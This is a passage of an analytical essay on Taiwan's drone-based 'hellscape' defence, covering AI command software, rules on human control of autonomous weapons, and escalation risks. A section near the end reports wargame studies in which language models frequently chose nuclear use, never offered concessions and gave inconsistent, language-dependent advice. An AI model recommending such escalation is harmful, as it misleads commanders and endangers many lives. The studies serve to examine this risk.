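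Anduril, the American maker of the Altius drone, also sells Lattice, software that links drones and sensors under one command system. Liao's *Taiwan bets on drone swarms with Anduril Lattice AI command* gives Lattice a key role in Taiwan's plans, but a budget line for Altius drones does not show that Taiwan has bought Lattice to run its whole force. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), criticises drone makers, including Anduril and Switchblade maker AeroVironment, for selling command software that handles only their own products. Taiwan buys from both companies and also builds its own drones, so its commanders could end up with several systems that do not share targets.

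Taiwan's military does not yet have common rules to prevent this. Chao and Bresnick (2026), in *Taiwan’s Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense*, reviewed nearly 50 articles on AI from Taiwan's military journals and its defence ministry's think tank. The Taiwanese experts they cite complain that the ministry has neither a unified AI framework nor common technical standards, so each service develops software for its own needs. In August 2026 defence officials said they expected to launch systems by the end of 2027 that connect counter-drone defences across the armed forces, according to Focus Taiwan's *Defense officials target 2027 for integrated counter-drone network* (2026). Kessler mentions reports of flaws in the state developer's earlier systems for this purpose.

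T-Dome also has a funding problem. AI can allocate interceptors better, but Taiwan still has to buy enough of them. Strong Bow, the planned outermost missile system, passed its operational tests, but the legislature left it out of the May 2026 special budget, as the Institute for the Study of War reports. *Enemy within?* (Chung, 2026) reports that by July officials thought supplementary funding that year was becoming less likely. In September the cabinet requested more money for air defence.

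### The cost of attacking any ship

Taiwan could aim at the most valuable ships if it had live tracks of them and a long-range link to its weapons. Pettyjohn and Campbell advise against counting on either, so they propose outer-layer weapons that attack any ship they meet. This keeps the weapons working under jamming, but would waste many of them on escorts, militia boats and decoys.

Better recognition software could recover some of the loss. Suppose again that 20 ships in a fleet of 100 carry troops, and that the software accepts 80% of the transports and 10% of the other ships as targets. It would accept 16 transports and eight other ships, so two thirds of the attacks would go to transports, compared with a fifth without the software. But a drone would reject about three of every four ships it met and spend longer under fire while searching. These error rates are invented, and real ones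 would depend on weather, jamming and how well the decoys worked.

Smarter weapons usually cost more. The May 2026 budget sets aside about $1.1 billion for 2,032 Altius drones, or roughly $540,000 each, including any support equipment. Pettyjohn and Campbell's estimates imply that Harpoon missiles disable one ship for every $8.9 million spent. To match that, a $540,000 drone would have to disable a ship about once in 16 launches, compared with once in 40 for the simple drones in their estimate. The comparison is rough, since 478 of the Altius drones are for surveillance and communications, but it suggests that good guidance has to raise the success rate a great deal to be a better use of money than more cheap drones.

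Attacking ships without distinguishing between them also creates a legal problem. Under the law of distinction, armed forces may aim only at military targets and must do what they feasibly can to avoid hitting civilians. A civilian ferry carrying Chinese troops is a military target, so China's use of requisitioned ships does not by itself make the plan unlawful. But a neutral container ship or fishing boat is normally not a military target, and a small radar that locks onto any ship probably could not tell it from the ferry.

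Commanders can reduce the danger by limiting where and when the weapons attack. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that drone boats could be allowed to attack only within designated areas. After days of bombardment, most merchant ships would probably have left the Strait, so an area drawn tightly around the fleet might contain few neutral vessels. The risk would be higher in the first hours of a surprise attack, or if a navigation error carried a drone outside the area. A mistaken attack on a neutral ship could widen the war.

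### Human control

Governments have not agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. American policy comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The directive groups weapons by how much the operator decides:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
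- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select its own targets, but a person can step in and stop it.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator".

A pixel-lock drone is semi-autonomous because the operator has already picked the landing craft. T-Dome would be operator-supervised if it fired unless someone stopped it. The outer-layer drones are harder to classify because a commander selects the fleet, which might count as a specific group of targets, but the drone selects the ship. If the drone finds a ship the commander did not know was there, the commander has not selected that target even as part of a group. In practice, the important human decision comes before launch, when the commander chooses the area and time of the attack.

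The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. It governs American forces, so it would apply to the American hellscape but not to Taiwan's. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to review the directive every year and to update it by 3 September, so the 2023 wording may since have changed.

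Analysts disagree about how far the update should go. The CSIS paper argues that the definition should cover command software as well as drones and missiles, since software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones may make the most important decision. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing terms, which people often confuse. CSIS's argument is stronger for systems like Lattice, because reviewing each drone separately could miss errors in how the software chooses targets for all of them. The Pentagon is also creating a command for these weapons, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported new deadlines for it in December.

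Taiwan's defence ministry did not specify which decisions a person must make when it described its AI plans in the two October 2025 statements. Chao and Bresnick report that the ministry also intends to set up an AI Governance Committee to classify risks, verify development and monitor security. The committee could draft rules on human control, but Taiwan would need them before it fielded weapons that attack any ship. Otherwise, junior officers might have to decide during an invasion how large an attack area could be and when to close it.

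### How much AI matters

Supporters of AI often emphasise speed. Josh Hu, a former US military official, claims that an AI-enabled command and surveillance system can identify targets in seconds, according to Taiwan News' *Former US military official says AI could speed up Taiwan’s kill chain* (2026). That would help air defence most, because crews may have only minutes to stop a ballistic missile. It would help less against ships, because a propeller drone would still need 27 minutes to fly 80 km. Cutting identification from ten minutes to ten seconds would therefore reduce the total time by only about a quarter.

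The CSIS paper, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, makes a stronger case, based on how many people drones need. In Ukraine, flying one small attack drone to its target takes three to six people. At that rate, a salvo of 20 would occupy 60 to 120 people, which is a lot for a military that struggles to keep its soldiers. Bondar and Mande conclude that software for coordinating drones will matter more than the drones themselves. They point to Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and civilians.

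Delta depends on communications that often work. Pettyjohn and Campbell plan for a battle in which communications mostly fail, and they think simple autonomy is enough for the outer layer. Their view is more convincing there, because the fleet is easy to find and a coordinating system is of little use to drones it cannot reach. CSIS's argument applies better to air defence and the last few kilometres, where crews are close together and might keep some links working. Taiwan could start with planned routes, radar homing and pixel lock, and add coordination software where links are most likely to survive.

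Full autonomy is still uncommon. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The two statements seem to conflict unless the second uses a looser definition of autonomy. They also write that narrower functions, such as target recognition and help with navigation, are routine in Ukraine.

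China's military has larger ambitions for AI. Commentaries published in August 2026 in PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper, predicted that AI-enabled swarms would make the whole battlefield visible and strikes extremely fast, according to a review by the Institute for the Study of War. The institute thinks the PLA probably regards the war in Ukraine as a passing stage before "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI and swarms dominate. Chinese naval researchers expect commanders to rely on a "super-brain" that processes data from every kind of sensor, China Brief reports. These writings show what Chinese officers want but are weak evidence of what their forces can do. The institute also judges that American export controls on advanced chips have constrained China's AI development.

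One PLA Daily article described a future in which armies win by breaking up the enemy's command system so that its forces cannot fight as a whole. The outer layer of the hellscape would be fairly resistant to this because its weapons are meant to fight separately. Taiwan's launch crews are more exposed, and AI may help China find their launchers more than it helps Taiwan find the ships. A fleet at sea is already hard to hide, but a pickup truck carrying drones looks like thousands of others, and image-recognition software could be very useful for sorting through them.

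## How autonomous weapons could escalate or restrain a conflict

If Chinese software gets better at picking Taiwan's drone trucks out of traffic, the PLA would gain more by bombing early, and Taiwan's commanders would be more afraid to wait. Autonomous weapons could also escalate a conflict by attacking the wrong ship, by reacting to each other before leaders can consult, or by making leaders more willing to take risks because no crew is at stake. But they might also deter an invasion, or keep the fighting in the Strait and away from the Chinese mainland.

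### Pressure to strike first

Suppose Taiwan sees landing ships loading in Chinese ports and starts moving drones from warehouses to hiding places. Chinese commanders might bring their bombardment forward to hit the drones before they are hidden. If Taiwan expected this, it might launch while the fleet was still forming up. Each side would think it was acting defensively. Surprise has a large place in Chinese military doctrine, according to *People's Republic of China Stratagems and Surprise Attacks* (Easton, 2026), so Taiwan has more reason to worry about waiting.

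Taiwan can reduce this pressure by dispersing its drones in peacetime, whereas storing them in a few full warehouses would increase it. If crews moved the drones around the island every few weeks, another move during a crisis would look normal, and a Chinese first strike would miss most of them.

Drone factories are a less urgent target. *The First Battle of the Next War*, a CSIS report based on 24 runs of a wargame of a Chinese invasion, warns that China could isolate Taiwan for weeks or months, so Taiwan has to start the war with everything it needs (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023; reproduced by The Republic of Agora, 2023). Bombing a factory would therefore have little effect on the first crossing, though it would matter in a longer war.

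In most runs of the CSIS game, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but suffered heavy losses, and the report concludes that American forces must be able to fight from bases in Japan. If long-range drones on those bases could stop the fleet, China would have a stronger reason to destroy the bases first. But attacking them would bring the United States into the war, and probably Japan. The Taiwanese hellscape weakens China's reason to attack the bases because its drones are already in Taiwan, though China would still worry about American missiles and aircraft. The CSIS report also argues that keeping US forces out of the fight at first would let China build a stronger foothold and raise the risk of escalation.

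### An attack on the wrong ship

Weapons that attack any ship they meet are most dangerous in a crisis short of war, when ferries, fishing boats and coast guard vessels are still at sea. Taiwan might send out armed drone boats as a precaution during a Chinese blockade exercise. If one lost track of its position and hit a Chinese ferry, Beijing would have to decide whether Taiwan had meant it. An article from NDU Press (2023) calls this accidental escalation, because nobody intended the event that began it. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts deliberately but doesn't realise how threatening its action will seem to the other.

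The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons because communications may be impossible in a war over Taiwan. That is a good argument once an invasion has begun, but before then the lack of communications is a serious drawback because nobody can call the weapon back.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) tested how experts would handle a similar accident. They divided 214 people with national-security backgrounds into 48 teams, which advised a US president in a simulated stand-off near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats. The organisers gave the teams differing accounts of a new AI-enabled weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. After the teams recommended rules for using the weapon, the president used it regardless of their advice,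 and a misfire killed Chinese militia members.

China's posture after the misfire had a detectable effect on the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. Teams that had begun with de-escalatory actions had a 65% chance of taking aggressive ones in the second round, compared with 94% for teams that had begun aggressively.

The experiment had only 48 teams, so it could have missed a small effect of accuracy or training. It also leaned towards American perspectives and cannot show how Chinese leaders would react to the deaths. Still, it is a reason not to assume that commanders will become more careful when engineers tell them a weapon is unreliable.

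Taiwan's best protection is to keep armed drones ashore until the fleet is crossing. This is fairly easy for aerial drones, which can reach the outer layer in under half an hour. Mines and slow underwater drones may have to leave earlier, so they need tighter rules about where they can go and when they become active.

### Machines that act faster than leaders

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a common fear that AI will cause "flash wars", which start or grow before people can intervene. For example, Taiwanese air-defence software might mistake a Chinese patrol for an attack and fire. Chinese software might then identify the launcher and order a strike on it. Leaders in Taipei and Beijing would learn about both decisions afterwards.

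The main experimental evidence is a wargame with AI and autonomous systems, described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that the other side wants to de-escalate. RAND calls the report exploratory, and one game cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

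A real commander who signalled determination as the players did, by giving machines more autonomy, would also make an accident more likely, and the enemy might not notice the change.

The slow outer-layer drones contribute little to this danger, since a commander has to launch them. The danger is greater with T-Dome and Chinese air defences, which have to react much faster. Taiwan could let software fire automatically at missiles heading for the island but require a person to approve any strike on the launcher that sent them. A strike on the launcher would probably kill people on the other side, which intercepting a missile does not.

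### Losing a drone instead of a pilot

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses these cases to introduce "remote-controlled restraint", the idea that governments retaliate less when they lose a machine than when they lose a crew.

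Lin-Greenberg tested the idea with 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The scenarios were identical except that four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three lost a crewed aircraft and the four people aboard.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force, and one agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a one in 35 chance that the three teams calling for strikes were the three that had lost a crew.

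Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They also favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. This suggests that pilot deaths explain only part of the difference.

The results fit the American response to Iran in 2019. After Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States answered with a cyberattack.

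However, leaders who expect a mild response may be more willing to send drones into dangerous places, and their opponents may be more willing to shoot the drones down. Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, calls this a moral hazard that makes clashes more frequent but generally less intense. Around Taiwan, that could mean many incidents between surveillance drones without a war. But Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if one side keeps losing drones, especially if its fleet is small, and Taiwan would reach that point before China.

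The experiments are much less informative about the hellscape itself, because they measured how Americans react to losing an unarmed drone, while the hellscape would use armed drones against crewed ships. If one hit a Chinese transport, Taiwan would lose a machine but China might lose hundreds of soldiers. Beijing would have little reason to show restraint just because the attacker had no crew. The argument that drones restrain escalation is therefore much stronger for peacetime patrols than for an invasion.

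### Keeping the war below the nuclear threshold

The hellscape could do most to restrain a conflict by preventing it. That depends on Chinese leaders believing that the drones would work, and drones alone may not persuade them. A RAND study for the US Air Force found that small improvements in capability are rarely decisive when deterrence fails, and that individual technologies usually contribute to the failure without being its main cause. RAND's 2020 wargame also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

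If deterrence failed, sinking ships in the Strait could make it unnecessary for the United States or Taiwan to bomb ports, airfields and missile launchers in China. Bombing the mainland could lead to nuclear escalation. Erickson (2025) points to new missile silos, at least three early-warning satellites and Russian assistance as signs that China is moving towards "launch on warning", which means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before it lands. Chinese officers might have only minutes to judge whether missiles heading for the mainland carried conventional warheads and whether their targets included China's nuclear forces, a decision that an attack on a landing ship would not force on them.

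The advantage depends on Taiwan and the United States limiting their targets. The long-range drones that Pettyjohn and Campbell want for the outer layer could also reach Chinese ports across the Strait. Commanders might be tempted to attack the transports there while they were crowded together and loading. Taiwan could lower the risk of escalation by announcing that it would use the drones only at sea, but Chinese planners would still have to prepare for strikes on the ports.

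The American version of Hellscape offers less protection against escalation. Its drones are meant to hold the Chinese fleet until other forces arrive, and those forces might then attack the mainland. *Taming the Hegemon* (Wuthnow, 2025) finds that PLA analysts already plan for American intervention up to and including such strikes.

A successful defence could also create a nuclear danger, because Chinese leaders who had lost a fleet might fear losing power and could threaten nuclear use to avoid admitting defeat. There is no direct evidence on what they would do. CNAS (2022) recommended that the Pentagon explore the risks of escalation in a war with China and plan for how a long war might end. Taiwan and Washington would need to offer Beijing a way to stop, such as letting damaged ships withdraw.

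### Advice from language models

Commanders might also use AI for advice on when to launch, what to threaten and how to end the war. A language model that drafts such advice is very different from the software that steers a drone towards a ship, so the performance of one is not evidence of how the other will perform. For example, if a model often recommends nuclear threats, that does not show that a drone will hit a ferry.

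The older experiments with language models are now mainly of historical interest. Lamparth and colleagues also ran their Taiwan Strait game with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Describing all the players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the models' choices, so they were poor substitutes for real people with different views.

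In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises between fictional states. In each turn, both models chose an action without seeing the other's choice. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines involved different crises, so the experiment cannot fully isolate the deadlines' effect. Payne also added random accidents that replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's full-scale nuclear wars, although the model had already chosen extreme actions in those turns. Payne calls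 the scenarios deliberately artificial.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reported much less alarming results. It tested eight models on many variations of 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, though the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

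Payne's 95% is the share of games that included nuclear use, while Jensen and colleagues' 2% is the share of single answers that chose it, so the two results are closer than they look. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably arises because Payne's models faced an opponent and could win or lose, while Jensen and colleagues asked separate multiple-choice questions.

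Inconsistency is the more practical problem for a commander. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Answers can also change with the language of the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same fictional crisis in different languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Taiwanese and American officers could therefore get different advice about the same crisis. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their study cannot show whether experts would be more consistent.

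Simple changes can make language models less likely to escalate a conflict. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day wargame with a small Mistral model. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the average escalation score by 48%, and prompting it to consider de-escalation first cut the score by 57%. They tested only one model, with ten runs for each change, and did not measure whether the simulated countries still achieved their aims. A model that always recommended restraint would score well on this test but could give bad advice to a country under invasion.

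For Taiwan, Payne's result on deadlines is the most worrying, because a commander watching the fleet approach would have very little time. Staff could reduce the danger by preparing options before a crisis and asking an AI model the same question several times. If its answers disagree, that is a reason not to rely on any of them.

### China's response to the hellscape

Chinese officials have scorned the American plan. Easton's study for the Naval War College quotes a defence ministry spokesman who said its advocates "should prepare to burn in hell". The PLA's leading media outlet called the United States a "paper tiger" and predicted that Taiwan's defenders would all be dead before American help arrived. In the defence publication Warrior Maven, Morris reports that Wang Yunfei, a retired Chinese naval officer, called the plan "wishful thinking" in 2024 and said China could jam the drones'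 control signals. Jamming is a reasonable objection to remote-controlled drones, but a weak one to drones that can operate without a control link.

Chinese technical experts have been more respectful of the hellscape and Replicator. Easton finds that many take both seriously and see large numbers of cheap drones as one of the keys to future war. Some also think the plan is a ploy to weaken China's determination to attack Taiwan and make China spend money on defences. This reading is partly right, since the hellscape is a denial strategy, and it could have both effects even if the drones were real.

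Besides shipborne lasers, the Chinese experts recommend better intelligence, better electronic warfare and attacks on American logistics lines. Such attacks could spread the war, because American supplies for Taiwan would probably pass through bases in Japan or Guam. China's response to the American hellscape could therefore create the same pressure to attack US bases early.

Easton concludes that Chinese leaders find the ideas unsettling but probably don't believe the United States has made them work. Their doubts are understandable given how little Replicator has publicly delivered. Successful exercises and visible stocks of drones might change their minds, but more speeches probably won't.

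### Strategic ambiguity

Washington refuses to say whether it would defend Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. Greggo (2024), in *Does the Hellscape strategy undermine U.S. strategic ambiguity regarding Taiwan?*, objects that publicising Paparo's plan signals that Washington may fight. Greggo suggests that it could also encourage China to attack sooner, because if China might be ready by 2027, its leaders would have little reason to wait until the United States had the drones to stop them.

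Wuthnow's findings answer the first part of this objection. PLA analysts have assumed for decades that American forces would intervene, so Paparo told them little about American intentions that they had not already assumed. Having a plan to fight also does not commit the United States to fighting, since the president would still have to decide. Presidents have probably done more than Paparo to change how Beijing sees American policy. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that Joe Biden repeatedly said the United States would defend Taiwan, while Trump has been more equivocal.

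The argument about timing is stronger, because announcing a weapon years before it is ready gives an opponent a reason to act in the meantime. But 2027 is the date by which Xi wants the PLA to be able to invade, and Pettyjohn and Campbell describe it as an internal benchmark. To act early, Chinese leaders would also have to believe the drones would make a later invasion much harder, and Easton's study suggests they doubt this.

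A hellscape defence does not make Taiwan's intentions ambiguous, because nobody expects Taiwan to hide its intention to defend itself. But Taiwan's government has published its production target for 2028, which could give China a reason to attack before the weapons are ready. Taiwan could reduce this risk by publicising new weapons only when its crews are ready to use them.
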